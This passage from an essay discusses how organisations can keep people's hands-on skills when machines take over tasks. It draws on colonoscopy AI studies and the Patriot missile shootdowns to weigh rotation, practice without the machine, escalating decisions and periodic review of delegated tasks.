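An organisation can try to maintain people's skills by rotating them between supervising machines and doing the work themselves. The colonoscopy studies are only indirect evidence for this, since neither tested rotation. The loss of skill appeared among the Polish doctors, who mixed work with and without AI, but not among the Norwegians, who did each in long blocks. This is a reason to try longer blocks, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show whether block length explains the difference.

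Rotation can also do harm if people move on too soon. Hawley reports that Patriot operators don't stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become truly proficient. If a brigade rotated the people who supervise its robots every few months, many people might try the job without any of them becoming good at it.

Regular practice without the machine is a more direct approach. According to The Decoder, experts responded to the Polish study by calling for such practice and for monitoring of doctors' performance. The advice is sensible, but recommending it doesn't show that it works. Hawley warns that it is hard to simulate extreme situations, which are the ones where skilled people need to step in. He recommends training people on hard cases that make them think, rather than on drills they can learn by rote.

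After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. A brigade should therefore vary its exercises and not only rehearse its last accident. It should also compare how well people do without the robots from one year to the next, since holding the exercise doesn't prove they have kept the skill.

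Moving decisions to a higher authority is quicker than rebuilding skills. After the Air Force took over Patriot's firing decisions, the system shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But it didn't fire at anything else either, and no more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never really tested. Hawley thinks an attack would often have left too little time to ask for permission.

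Periodic review addresses the growth in the machines' share of tasks, but somebody has to act on what it finds. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers of automated air defence, but when he urged caution with Patriot's automatic mode, it had no effect. The Army had 11 years to act on the paper before the shootdowns. Afterwards, a specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

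A brigade's review could list every task it has delegated, how many minutes of attention each needs per hour, and who last did it by hand. Once one person's total reached 42 minutes an hour (70%), the brigade would have to take back a task or find more attention before delegating another. No study has yet shown that such reviews prevent drift, and the minutes would be rough estimates. The brigade could make the review more reliable by taking back one randomly chosen task for a week each year. If nobody can do the rota without the agent, for example, the brigade can retrain someone while the agent still works.
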